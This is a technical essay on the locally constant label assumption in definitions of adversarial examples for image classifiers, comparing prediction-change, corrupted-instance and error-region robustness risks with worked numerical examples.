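# The locally constant label assumption in definitions of adversarial examples

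## Classifiers, small perturbations and the label that is held fixed

An adversarial example, in the usual sense, is an input that a machine learning model gets wrong even though it differs only slightly from one the model gets right. A typical case is a photograph of a panda with a faint pattern added. The altered photograph looks identical to the original to a person, but the model names a different animal. Researchers study such inputs partly because an attacker might exploit them and partly because they suggest that a model can score well on ordinary test images without having learned the concepts behind the labels.

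To judge whether a model has misclassified an altered picture, we need the correct label for that picture. Most research on adversarial examples assumes that it is the same as the original picture's label, which is called the locally constant label assumption. The assumption is harmless as long as an altered picture of a panda still shows a panda. If the alteration turns the panda into something else, a model that correctly labels the altered picture is counted as wrong.

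### Norms, balls and a radius of 8/255

A classifier is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$ and returns one label from a finite list. For an image, $x$ is a long vector of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel. The true label $c(x)$ is the correct label for $x$. A theorist may define it by stipulating a target function or taking the most probable class, while for photographs people usually judge which label is correct.

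To say that two images are close, one needs a measure of distance, and a norm supplies it by assigning a size to the difference $x' - x$. Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, a survey of the field, list three measures in common use. $L_0$ counts the pixels that differ. $L_2$ is ordinary Euclidean distance, which can stay small even when many pixels change a little. $L_\infty$, the maximum norm, is the largest change to any single value. The perturbation ball around $x$ is the set of all inputs within a chosen distance $r$, the radius:

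$$B_r(x) = \{x' : \|x' - x\| \le r\}.$$

The most common radius in work on image classifiers is 8/255 in the maximum norm. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so one step is 1/255 on a scale from 0 to 1. A radius of 8/255 therefore lets every value in the image move up or down independently by as many as eight steps, about 3% of the full range. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in total. Unless a value is close to 0 or 255, it can take 17 settings within this radius, so the ball of allowed images contains about $17^{3072}$ distinct images, a number with nearly 3,800 digits.

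A linear classifier gives the simplest illustration of why changes this small should matter. It multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) considered $n$ weights of average magnitude $m$. If an attacker shifts every input value by $\epsilon$ in the direction of the sign of its weight, the sum moves by $\epsilon m n$. Each value changes by only $\epsilon$, but the effect on the output grows with the number of values. They argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same to happen.

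### Training against the worst input in the ball

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters $\theta$ so as to reduce the average of a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, a number that is large when the model gives little probability to the label $y$ for the input $x$. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside this average:

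$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le r} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

In the inner part of the formula, the attacker searches for the perturbation $\delta$ of size at most $r$ that makes the loss largest for each pair of an image and its label from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$. Training then changes $\theta$ to lower the average of these worst losses. Mądry and colleagues state the formula for any set of allowed perturbations; limiting their size to $r$ makes this set the perturbation ball.

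In practice the search is approximate. The usual method, projected gradient descent, computes which direction raises the loss for each pixel value, moves every value a small step that way, pulls back any value that has left the ball, and repeats. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with seven such steps per image at a radius of 8/255. It correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered test images and 45.8% of test images altered by a twenty-step attack.

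The formula assumes that the label stays fixed, because the loss compares the model's output on $x+\delta$ with $y$, the label of $x$, rather than with the true label $c(x+\delta)$. A person could not easily supply the true label, because the procedure generates new perturbed images throughout training. Goodfellow and colleagues had explicitly acknowledged that labels were copied three years earlier, when they compared adversarial training to active learning. In active learning a model requests labels for new points, but adversarial training replaces the human who would supply them with "a heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points". If a copied label is wrong, the procedure trains the model to give that wrong label.

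### How attack suites measure robust accuracy

Researchers use the same copied label to score a trained model. Ideally, robust accuracy would be the share of test inputs for which the classifier predicts the original label at every point of the ball. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko et al., 2020), the paper behind a widely used public ranking of robust image classifiers, points out that computing this share exactly is intractable in general, and NP-hard even for networks with a single layer.

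Evaluators therefore estimate robust accuracy by attacking the model. A test input fails if the attack finds any point in its ball where the prediction differs from the original label, and passes otherwise. The fraction of inputs that pass is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because a better attack might have succeeded on some of them. Certification methods prove for particular inputs that no such point exists, which gives a lower bound, often far below the true value.

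A weak attack gives a loose upper bound on a model's robust accuracy, and for years this made many published defences look more robust than they were. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks that needs no manual tuning. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that set their own step sizes and try to increase different losses. The third looks for the smallest perturbation that reaches a chosen wrong class, and the fourth, Square Attack, does not use the model's internals. The attacks run in sequence, each on the inputs that the earlier ones failed to break. Across more than 50 published models, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original papers had reported in all cases but one, often by more than 10%.

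The benchmark runs AutoAttack at fixed radii. In the maximum norm, the radius is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. In the Euclidean norm, the radius for CIFAR-10 is 0.5. In 2021, the leading CIFAR-10 entry in the maximum norm had an ordinary accuracy of 92.23% and a robust accuracy of 66.56%.

The suite searches only for changed predictions. It does not check whether an image it finds still shows what the original showed. Better attacks bring the measured figure closer to the ideal one, but the ideal figure is also calculated with the label copied from the original image, so they cannot correct an error in that label.

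### The assumption stated exactly

For a radius $r$ and an input $x$, the locally constant label assumption is

$$c(x') = c(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \in B_r(x).$$

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, call this condition "truth proximity". They accept it for some natural cases, such as images that look alike to the people whose judgement fixes the label, but deny that it holds in general. Comparing the prediction at $x'$ with the true label of $x$ gives the same result as comparing it with the true label of $x'$ if the condition holds, but if it fails, definitions based on these two comparisons can differ on whether $x'$ is an adversarial example.

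The condition must also specify which inputs $x$ it applies to, because it can hold at every possible input only if the problem has a single class. An image of a cat can be changed into an image of a truck through a series of intermediate images, in steps no longer than $r$. If the condition held at every input, each step would preserve the true label, so the cat and the truck would have the same label. The same argument applies to any two images.

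The usable version applies to inputs that the data actually supply:

$$\Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\exists\, x' \in B_r(x) : c(x') \ne c(x)\right] = 0.$$

This version assumes that almost every input drawn from the data has a ball of radius $r$ around it in which the true label is constant. Boundaries between true classes still exist, but they lie away from the data, among images such as blends of a cat and a truck that no camera would produce. Two typical inputs of different classes must therefore be more than $2r$ apart, since otherwise the midpoint between them would belong to both balls and need two labels. Goodfellow and colleagues included a similar condition when they expected a classifier to give nearby inputs the same class "for problems with well-separated classes".

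If the probability in the formula is a small $p$ rather than zero, replacing the copied labels with the true ones changes the share of inputs with an adversarial example in their ball by at most $p$, because the two counts agree on every input whose ball has a constant label. A robust accuracy of 66% would then change by at most 0.1 percentage points if $p$ were one in a thousand, but could change by as much as 20 points if $p$ were one in five.

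Some radii are too large. Mądry and colleagues, objecting to an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at a radius of 0.7, noted that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than half its range can turn any image into the same uniform grey. No classifier can correctly label that grey image for all the different images it could have come from.

Croce and colleagues state the assumption for the radii in current use in two ways that are not quite equivalent. They first write that researchers typically choose the set of perturbations so that all points in it keep the original label. They later write that, for their own radii, the label "should stay the same for each in-distribution input" within the set. Read naturally, the later wording is weaker because it does not cover perturbed images outside the data distribution, which are the kind that attacks mostly produce. The word "should"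 also indicates that they are describing what they intended when choosing the radii, not a measurement.

### From a remark about pictures to a rule for whole balls

The assumption dates from the paper that introduced the term "adversarial examples", *Intriguing properties of neural networks* by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013). They wrote in the introduction that a small perturbation cannot change the object category of an image, but later made the milder claim that tiny perturbations "do not normally change the underlying class". They chose a wrong label $l$ and searched for the smallest perturbation, in Euclidean distance, that made the network predict $l$. The true label is used only after that search, in the judgement that a picture altered so little must still show the same thing. Few people would dispute that judgement for AlexNet, an early image network, where the average distortion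 was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two steps on a 0 to 255 pixel scale.

Goodfellow and colleagues switched to the maximum norm and justified it by the precision of the data rather than human vision. An 8-bit image discards differences smaller than 1/255, so a classifier should not react to differences that the camera or file would have discarded. This is a good argument for perturbations below 1/255, but their experiments on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, used a radius of 0.25. There they argued instead that each pixel means roughly "ink" or "no ink", and that people read the altered digits without difficulty.

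By 2017 the radius had become a fixed property of each dataset. Mądry and colleagues used 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, and said they chose the set of perturbations to capture perceptual similarity. Robey's 2024 doctoral dissertation, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, still uses both values. Fixing the radius required a stronger assumption about labels. Szegedy's search ends at one image very close to the original, so only that image has to keep the original's label. A formula that takes the worst case over a ball assumes that every image in the ball has the same label, out to the corners.

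Researchers had two reasons to accept this assumption. One was that the changes were meant to be invisible, and an invisible change cannot alter what a picture shows. The other was that perturbed images come without labels. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018), the text of a lecture, explains that having people label every attack image would be slow and expensive, and that copying the label of a nearby clean image is a cheap, automatic substitute.

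Of the two reasons, invisibility favours a small radius, while Goodfellow's favours a large one. He uses the ball to extend known labels over as much of the input space as possible, so he wants the largest radius that does not change the class, and he calls the aim of imperceptibility a common misconception. A researcher who follows this advice sets the radius just below the point where the assumption fails. The invisibility argument is also weaker at 8/255 than it was for Szegedy's pictures. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) reports that even simple algorithms detect AutoAttack's changes at that radius almost perfectly. This does not prove that a person would see the changes, let alone that the label has changed, but it does show that the changes are not negligible.

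The need to copy labels safely also guides the choice of norm. Goodfellow compared distances between MNIST digits, leaving out the 1s because many look like 7s. In Euclidean distance, the nearest pair of different digits, a 4 and a 9, were 2.83 apart, while a 4 covered with random noise was 4.8 from its clean original. A Euclidean ball wide enough to include the noisy 4 could therefore include a 9. The maximum norm ordered these cases correctly, with the noise at 0.3 and the nearest pair of different digits at 0.76. The 0.76 distance is also more than twice the usual MNIST radius, as the separation condition requires, but this does not guarantee that every point inside each ball keeps its label.

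### A definition without a ball

Goodfellow, who says he coined the term while helping to write the 2013 paper, prefers a definition from a 2017 blog post he wrote with colleagues at OpenAI, which defines an adversarial example as an input that an attacker has deliberately designed to make a model err. This definition does not require an original image, a small change to it, or a label that is held fixed. He illustrates it with a photograph he took of an apple in a mesh bag, which a leading vision model tagged only as "material". The photograph had no clean version from which to copy a label, but he counts it as an adversarial example because he went looking for a setting that would confuse the model.

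He adds that errors are judged against correct behaviour. Human labellers approximate this standard but do not define it, since people also fall for illusions. He also counts inputs from failed attacks as adversarial examples, because otherwise the error rate on adversarial examples would be 100% by definition.

Under this definition, the model errs when its answer is wrong for the input it receives. Checking this requires knowing the right answer for that input, which copying the original label avoids. Goodfellow therefore returns to the norm ball for benchmarking. He calls it a toy game that is useful for basic research because it is clear and hard to win, but warns that it does not model real security problems.

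The small-perturbation definition has remained in use regardless. Zhao's *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on deep learning theory for researchers and graduate students, has a chapter on adversarial robustness and data poisoning that covers threat models, robust optimisation (the framework of Mądry's formula) and certified defences. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) opens with a picture of a panda for which the network gives "a different, incorrect output" after a very small change. Comparing the network's outputs is enough to show that they differ, but the new output is incorrect only if the altered picture still shows a panda.

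## Three ways to judge a perturbed input

An attacker changes an input $x$ into a nearby input $x'$, and the classifier $f$ returns a label for $x'$. Researchers judge whether that label is an error by comparing it with the classifier's label for the original input, $f(x)$, the true label of the original, $c(x)$, or the true label of the perturbed input, $c(x')$. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019) observe in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* that papers often leave this choice implicit.

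Diochnos and colleagues named the three resulting definitions prediction-change, corrupted-instance and error-region. Each has its own robust risk, the probability that a random input has an adversarial example in its perturbation ball:

$$
\begin{aligned}
R^{\mathrm{PC}}_r &= \Pr_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\exists\, x' \in B_r(x) : f(x') \ne f(x)\right] && \text{(prediction-change)}\\
R^{\mathrm{CI}}_r &= \Pr_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\exists\, x' \in B_r(x) : f(x') \ne c(x)\right] && \text{(corrupted-instance)}\\
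R^{\mathrm{ER}}_r &= \Pr_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\exists\, x' \in B_r(x) : f(x') \ne c(x')\right] && \text{(error-region)}
\end{aligned}
$$

The prediction-change risk doesn't depend on the true labels, so a classifier that gives every input the same label has a risk of zero, however often that label is wrong. In the corrupted-instance definition, $x'$ is a damaged copy of $x$, and the classifier should recover the true label of $x$. The error-region risk is the chance that an attacker can push a random input into the error region, the set of inputs on which $f$ and $c$ disagree. At a radius of zero, the corrupted-instance and error-region risks both reduce to the ordinary error rate.

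*On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) calls the error-region risk "exact in the ball", because it is zero only if $f$ matches the truth at every point of the ball. It calls the corrupted-instance risk "constant in the ball", because it is zero only if $f$ gives every point of the ball the label of $x$. It does not name the prediction-change risk, but notes that much of the work on whether adversarial examples are inevitable relies on it. The training formula and the attack suites described in the previous section use the corrupted-instance definition.

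### When the definitions agree

If $f$ classifies $x$ correctly, then $f(x) = c(x)$, so the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions give the same adversarial examples in the ball, whatever the true label of $x'$. Diochnos and colleagues call the requirement that $f$ classify $x$ correctly "initial correctness". If the locally constant label assumption holds at $x$, the corrupted-instance and error-region definitions agree, even if $f$ misclassifies $x$. If both conditions hold, all three definitions agree.

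Initial correctness fails on a known share of inputs, namely the ordinary error rate. A misclassified $x$ counts as a corrupted-instance failure at once, because $x$ lies in its own ball, and on all other inputs the two definitions agree. It follows that

$$R^{\mathrm{PC}}_r \;\le\; R^{\mathrm{CI}}_r \;\le\; R^{\mathrm{PC}}_r + \Pr_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}[f(x)\ne c(x)].$$

For a classifier with an ordinary error of 8%, the corrupted-instance risk is at most 8 percentage points above the prediction-change risk, and anyone with a labelled test set can measure the difference. The corrupted-instance and error-region risks differ by at most $p$, the share of balls in which the true label changes. A labelled test set provides no information about $p$ because it gives the true label only at the centre of each ball.

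Either of these two risks can be larger than the other. Gourdeau and colleagues draw a case in which the classifier gives every point in the ball around each data point that data point's correct label, so the corrupted-instance risk is zero. But the boundary between the true classes passes through some of the balls, so the error-region risk is positive. In their example of parity functions, the corrupted-instance risk is larger. A parity function outputs whether the number of 1s among certain chosen bits is odd or even, so flipping any chosen bit changes the correct answer. A classifier that computes the parity perfectly has an error-region risk of 0, but its corrupted-instance risk is 1 as soon as the attacker may flip one bit.

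Some definitions require $f$ to classify the original input correctly. In *Get Global Guarantees*, Mu and Lim (2025) count $x'$ as an adversarial example only if $f$ labels $x$ correctly and gives $x'$ a different label, a definition they describe as widely accepted. The share of inputs with an adversarial example is then the corrupted-instance risk minus the ordinary error. Because $f$ must be correct on $x$, their definition differs from one based on true labels only in assuming a locally constant label. They ask whether an original that $f$ gets wrong should count as an adversarial example of a neighbour that $f$ gets right, but they leave the question open and keep the definition. Suggala and co-authors use a stricter definition, in which the prediction must differ from both $c(x)$ and $c(x')$.

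### Counting bit flips

Diochnos and colleagues compared the definitions on a problem small enough to calculate by hand. An input is a string of $n$ bits, and all strings are equally likely. The true label comes from a monotone conjunction, a rule that outputs 1 exactly when the bits at certain fixed positions are all 1. The distance between two strings is the number of bits in which they differ.

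If the true rule lists three positions and a learner has found exactly this rule, only the three listed bits matter, and they have eight possible settings. An attacker who may flip one bit can change the label of 111 from 1 to 0, and the labels of 110, 101 and 011 from 0 to 1. The other four settings have at least two zeros, so their label stays 0 after a single flip. The prediction can therefore change for $(1+3)/8$, or half, of all inputs, and the corrupted-instance risk is 0.5. The error-region risk is 0 at every radius, because the learner labels every input correctly, including the perturbed inputs that the corrupted-instance risk counts as failures.

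Now let the true rule list three positions while the learner's rule lists those three and seven more. The learner is wrong when the first three bits are all 1 but the other seven are not all 1, which happens for 127 of the 1,024 settings of the ten bits, or about 12% of inputs. For the string 0110010110, both rules output 0. An attacker would have to turn all five zeros into ones to change the learner's answer, but can make the learner wrong by flipping only the first bit. The true label then becomes 1, because the first three bits are all 1, while the learner still outputs 0. Neither the prediction-change nor the corrupted-instance definition counts this as an error, because the prediction has not changed and still matches the label of the original string.

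Averaging over all inputs gives a measure that Diochnos and colleagues call robustness, the mean number of flips from a random input to its nearest adversarial example. Their theorem puts the prediction-change robustness of any conjunction at half its number of variables plus a tiny correction, here $10/2 + 2^{-10}$, or about 5 flips. For the error-region definition they prove an upper limit of one more than the length of the shorter rule, here 4. A direct count gives the exact figures:

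| Definition | Perfect learner: risk at one flip | Ten-variable learner: risk at one flip | Ten-variable learner: mean flips to an adversarial example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction-change | 50% | 1.1% | 5.00 |
| Corrupted-instance | 50% | 12.8% | 4.56 |
| Error-region | 0% | 49.7% | 1.51 |

Which learner is more robust depends on the definition. If we count prediction changes, the ten-variable learner is far more robust than the perfect one, because it outputs 0 on nearly every input. If we count real errors, the perfect learner cannot fail, while at most one flip is enough to make the ten-variable learner fail on half of all inputs.

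Diochnos and colleagues found the same pattern with FIND-S, a standard learning algorithm. It starts from the conjunction of all variables and deletes a variable whenever an example with label 1 has a 0 in that position. They ran it on strings of 100 bits with 7,232 training examples. When the true rule had 20 or more variables, a random string satisfied it less than once in a million draws, so the algorithm almost always received no examples with label 1 and kept all 100 variables. The learned rule's ordinary error was still below 0.01%, because it and the true rule both output 0 on almost every string. Its robustness was about 50 flips by the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions, but by the error-region definition it was about half the length of the true rule, or roughly 10 flips for a rule with 20 variables.

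The three figures differed much less for a second algorithm, which builds conjunctions of at most eight variables, and they were nearly equal when the true rule had 20 or more variables. The gap between the definitions is largest when the learned rule is much longer than the true one.

These results prove that the definitions can give different answers even on a very simple problem, but they are weak evidence about photographs. When the rule has three variables, half of all strings lie within one flip of a change in the true label, so the locally constant label assumption fails by construction. With 20 variables, the typical string is ten flips from any such change, and at a radius of one or two flips all three risks would be close to the ordinary error rate, which is tiny. The large gap for FIND-S appears only because the average distance to an adversarial example is measured with no limit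 on how far the attacker may go.

### What one has to know

The definitions also differ in what an evaluator must know to apply them. The prediction-change risk requires only the classifier's outputs, so unlabelled images are enough. The corrupted-instance risk requires one true label per test input, which every test set supplies. The error-region risk requires the true label at every point of the ball.

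Gourdeau and colleagues prefer the error-region risk but regard this as its obvious disadvantage. A learner could evaluate the risk with membership queries, in which it picks any input and receives the true label. On bit strings, each ball is finite, so queries are enough in principle. If inputs are vectors of real numbers, a ball contains infinitely many points, and Gourdeau and colleagues find it unclear how to evaluate either their exact or their constant risk without further assumptions, such as a limit on how quickly the functions can vary.

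In practice, even a finite ball is too large to check in full, so evaluators rely on attacks. They can tell whether an attack has succeeded under the corrupted-instance definition by comparing the prediction at each candidate with the original input's stored label, whereas the error-region definition would require a new label for every candidate.

Wang and colleagues set aside the error-region definition as "typically not measurable". For judging the overall quality of a network, they also reject the prediction-change definition, because a trivial network that always makes the same wrong prediction would pass. They therefore settle on the corrupted-instance definition. Gourdeau and colleagues mention that this definition also works for data whose labels do not follow from any fixed function of the input, because it uses only the label that came with each example.

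Diochnos and colleagues accept these as reasons for measuring the corrupted-instance risk, but they separate the definition of robustness from the methods for estimating it. They define robustness by the error-region risk, and the other two risks can serve as approximations when the true label at $x'$ is unavailable. This seems the right approach for anyone who wants to know how often a classifier will be wrong. The locally constant label assumption then becomes a claim about the quality of an estimate, which may be excellent at one radius and poor at another. The drawback is that researchers usually cannot check the definition directly.

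### Who decides the label of an unnatural image

The error-region definition also assumes that $c(x')$ exists. It does for conjunctions, because the rule assigns a label to every string. For photographs, the usual ways of determining a true label mostly give the same answer, but they can give different answers once an attacker adds a pattern, because the result is an image no camera would have produced.

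A theorist can stipulate a target function $c$ that covers all inputs. The correct label $c(x')$ is then always defined, but it may be impossible to learn from the data. Gourdeau and colleagues describe bit strings in which the first two bits are always equal. One possible target copies the first bit and another copies the second. The two targets agree on every string the data can contain, but they disagree once an attacker flips either bit. No number of examples could show which answer is wrong for the flipped string. An answer is wrong only relative to the target the theorist chose, and nobody has written down such a function for photographs.

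The data distribution determines the Bayes classifier, which predicts the most probable class at each input. That makes it seem less arbitrary, but the probability of a class given an input is meaningful only for inputs that the distribution can produce. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2025) places perturbed images outside that set. A Bayes classifier can give those images any label without increasing its ordinary error, so it provides no standard for judging them. If one instead assumes a distribution that gives every possible image some small probability, the label of a perturbed panda depends on how the theorist shaped the distribution's tails.

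People can also judge perturbed images. They recognise a panda under a layer of noise even if they have never seen that exact picture. Petersen and Zech build their definition on this ability. Their ground-truth classifier represents how a person would label an image and has three values. In their example, 1 means panda, −1 means wombat, and 0 means the image is irrelevant or nonsensical. An ordinary photograph of a panda gets 1, and so does the same image with faint noise added, even though it is no longer a photograph. Pure noise gets 0 because it shows neither animal.

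With the true label $c$ taking these values, they call $x'$ an adversarial example to $x$ if three conditions hold:

$$\|x'-x\| \le \delta, \qquad c(x)\,c(x') > 0, \qquad f(x) = c(x) \ \text{ and } \ f(x') \ne c(x').$$

The product in the middle is positive only if both images belong to the same valid class. The product is negative if the perturbation turns the panda into a wombat and zero if it turns the panda into noise, so the altered image doesn't count as an adversarial example in either case.

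Petersen and Zech's middle condition excludes nonsensical images, whose true label is 0, from the comparison. The classifier in their setting can answer only panda or wombat, so its answer never matches the true label of such an image. Under the plain error-region definition, every nonsensical image would therefore be an error, and once the radius was large enough for each ball to contain one, every classifier would have a risk of 1.

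Their definition also removes the earlier disagreement, because it requires the original to be correctly classified and the true label to be the same at both points, which are the conditions under which all three comparisons give the same result. These conditions apply to each pair of images separately, so the label may change elsewhere in the ball. As with the error-region definition, an evaluator needs the true label of each perturbed image. The definition also excludes some real mistakes, such as when the altered panda now shows a wombat and the classifier still answers panda.

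Whether the best possible classifier can have adversarial examples depends on the standard chosen. Petersen and Zech say that a distribution exhausts the domain if every conceivable input is either something the distribution can produce or nonsense. In that case a Bayes classifier has no adversarial examples, because it agrees with people on every input to which they assign a valid class. But if people can classify some images that the distribution cannot produce, such as the noisy panda, even a Bayes classifier may get them wrong. High ordinary accuracy does not rule out these errors, because it is measured only on images the distribution can produce.

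A classifier that falls short of the Bayes standard makes mistakes on real data, but it need not have adversarial examples in their sense. On an exhaustive distribution, it has none if every input it misclassifies is more than $\delta$ away from every correctly classified input of the same class.

People sometimes cannot decide how to label an image. Diochnos and colleagues cite work on images designed to mislead people who have little time to decide, and consider these images confusing enough that "I do not know" would be a plausible reply. This reply differs from Petersen and Zech's label 0, which means that a person has judged the image to show neither animal. Someone who does not know has not reached a judgement, but might after a longer look. A definition based on human labels therefore has to specify the viewing conditions and how to treat images on which people remain undecided. Diochnos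 and colleagues note that learning theory has models in which the source of labels may return no label, but they do not use this idea in their own definitions.

### A formula linking accuracy and robustness

*Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (Liu, February 2026), a book chapter on classifiers of ordinary data and of quantum states, tries to connect the definitions with a formula. Liu calls a perturbation relevant if it changes the true class of the input and irrelevant if it does not. This distinction does not depend on size, so a small perturbation can be either kind. She wants a classifier to be robust only to irrelevant perturbations.

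The formula concerns one given perturbation, which turns each input $x$ into a particular $\tilde{x}$, and so it leaves out the search for the worst point in a ball. Let $A$ be the ordinary accuracy, $A_{\mathrm{CI}}$ the probability that $f(\tilde{x}) = c(x)$, and $A_{\mathrm{PC}}$ the probability that $f(\tilde{x}) = f(x)$. Liu assumes that all classes are equally common, both among the true labels and among the predictions. Her theorem, slightly rearranged, states that

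$$A_{\mathrm{CI}} = A\,A_{\mathrm{PC}} + (1-A)(1-A_{\mathrm{PC}}).$$

With two classes, the prediction on $\tilde{x}$ matches the label of the original input if the original prediction was right and stayed the same, or was wrong and changed. The two terms of the formula are meant to be the probabilities of these cases. With an accuracy of 0.9 and a prediction-change robustness of 0.8, the terms are 0.72 and 0.02, so the corrupted-instance accuracy is 0.74. Liu infers that if the perturbation changes more than half of the predictions, a more accurate classifier will do worse on corrupted inputs.

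The proof multiplies $A$ by $A_{\mathrm{PC}}$, which is valid only if right and wrong answers are equally likely to change, but the theorem doesn't state this assumption. With two classes and $A = A_{\mathrm{PC}} = 0.9$, the formula gives a corrupted-instance accuracy of 0.82. The true value is 1 if the perturbation changes only wrong answers, and 0.8 if it changes only right answers, which is what an attacker would aim for.

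The formula also fails for more than two classes, because a perturbation can change one wrong answer into another. For example, if a classifier guesses at random among ten equally common classes and a perturbation always moves its guess to the next class, its accuracy is 0.1 before and after, but the formula gives 0.9 for the corrupted inputs. The inequality $A_{\mathrm{CI}} \ge A + A_{\mathrm{PC}} - 1$ does hold in general. It is the single-perturbation version of the bound given earlier for whole balls.

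Liu also defines an error-region accuracy, the probability that $f(\tilde{x}) = c(\tilde{x})$, but leaves it out of the analysis because the other measures seem more natural to her. The theorem therefore relates only two of the three definitions. Her distinction between relevant and irrelevant perturbations relates error-region accuracy to corrupted-instance accuracy in two cases. If the perturbation is irrelevant for every input, the two accuracies are equal. If it is relevant for every input and there are two classes, each prediction matches exactly one of $c(x)$ and $c(\tilde{x})$, so the accuracies sum to 1.

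In one of Liu's examples, quantum states of two classes lie so close together that a very small perturbation turns the states of each class into those of the other. A classifier with accuracy $A$ then has a corrupted-instance accuracy of $1-A$, which Liu calls a maximal trade-off between the two. She adds that these perturbations change the true class. Error-region accuracy, which compares predictions with the new classes, is therefore still $A$. A classifier with 95% accuracy would have a corrupted-instance accuracy of 5% and an error-region accuracy of 95%. Liu also constructs trade-offs of this kind in which the perturbation does not change the true class.

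## When a correct prediction counts as adversarial

Liu's example, in which a classifier fails the test by giving correct answers, exposes a conflict between four claims that each look reasonable but cannot all be true:

1. An adversarial example is an input on which the classifier makes an error.
2. An input $x'$ in the ball around $x$ is an adversarial example if $f(x') \ne c(x)$.
3. Some balls contain an $x'$ whose true label $c(x')$ differs from $c(x)$.
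4. A prediction equal to $c(x')$ is not an error.

When a perturbation changes the true label of $x$, a classifier that labels the perturbed input $x'$ correctly must predict something other than $c(x)$. A definition that compares the prediction with $c(x)$ therefore counts $x'$ as an adversarial example and the prediction as an error, even though the prediction equals the true label $c(x')$. Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018) objected to the usual training formula for this reason in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, arguing that a classifier should not be penalized for changing its answer when the true label changes.

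There are three main responses to this problem. The first is to deny that true labels change within the radii that researchers use, which is a factual claim about the data. The second is to change the definition, either by comparing the prediction with $c(x')$, as the error-region definition and the self-consistent robust error do, or by ignoring perturbations that change the label. The third is to hold that $c(x)$ is still the right answer for $x'$.

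The term "adversarial example" could also refer to any unwanted sensitivity instead of to an error. Gourdeau and colleagues similarly describe the corrupted-instance risk as a measure of how sensitive the output is to corruption of the input, whereas the error-region risk measures fidelity to the target. The drawback is that robust accuracy would no longer measure how often a model is wrong.

### A threshold on a line

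The contradiction matters even when the input is a single number. Suppose inputs are uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, the true label is 0 below 0.5 and 1 from 0.5 upwards, and an attacker can move an input by at most 0.1. The attacker can move 0.48 to 0.52, where the true label is 1. The true classifier, with its threshold at 0.5, outputs 1 and so fails the test. It also fails for every other input within 0.1 of the threshold, so its corrupted-instance risk is 0.2 even though it is never wrong.

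A classifier with its threshold at 0.6 mislabels every input between 0.5 and 0.6, or 10% of all inputs. Its corrupted-instance risk is also 0.2. Inputs below 0.5 all pass because the attacker cannot push them as far as 0.6. Inputs between 0.5 and 0.7 all fail because they are already below 0.6 or can be pushed there. When the attacker moves 0.48 to 0.52, this classifier still predicts 0 and passes, although the correct label is now 1. The moved input is an invariance-based adversarial example. Every threshold between 0.4 and 0.6 has the same risk.

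No classifier can get below 0.2 here. Each input $x$ between 0.3 and 0.5 can be paired with the input $x + 0.2$, which has a different true label. The attacker can move both inputs to their midpoint, where the classifier can give only one answer, so it must fail on at least one input in each pair. The pairs cover 40% of all inputs, so the classifier fails on at least 20%.

The true classifier has a risk of $2r$ for radii $r$ up to 0.5, while a classifier that always answers 0 has a risk of 0.5 at every radius. Above a radius of 0.25, the constant classifier therefore has a lower risk than the true one.

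Even at the original radius, the true classifier can have a higher risk than the threshold at 0.6 if the inputs are unevenly spread. Let the density be 1.6 to the left of 0.5 and 0.4 to the right, so that 80% of inputs have label 0. The threshold at 0.6 still fails only between 0.5 and 0.7, where 8% of inputs now lie, while the true classifier fails between 0.4 and 0.6, where 20% lie. By the pairing argument, no classifier can have a risk below 0.08, so a training procedure that minimised this risk perfectly, with unlimited data, would produce a classifier that is wrong on some inputs.

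| Inputs and radius | Classifier | Ordinary error | Corrupted-instance risk | Error-region risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0.1 | True threshold, 0.5 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Uniform, 0.1 | Threshold at 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Uniform, 0.3 | True threshold, 0.5 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Uniform, 0.3 | Always 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Uneven, 0.1 | True threshold, 0.5 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Uneven, 0.1 | Threshold at 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.24 |

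### Where a constant answer beats the truth

On bit strings, allowing a single flip can be enough to give a constant classifier a lower corrupted-instance risk than the true function. In the parity example, the true function has a risk of 1 at one flip. Gourdeau's (2023) doctoral thesis, *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, compares this with a classifier that always answers 0, which has a risk of only 1/2 if all strings are equally likely.

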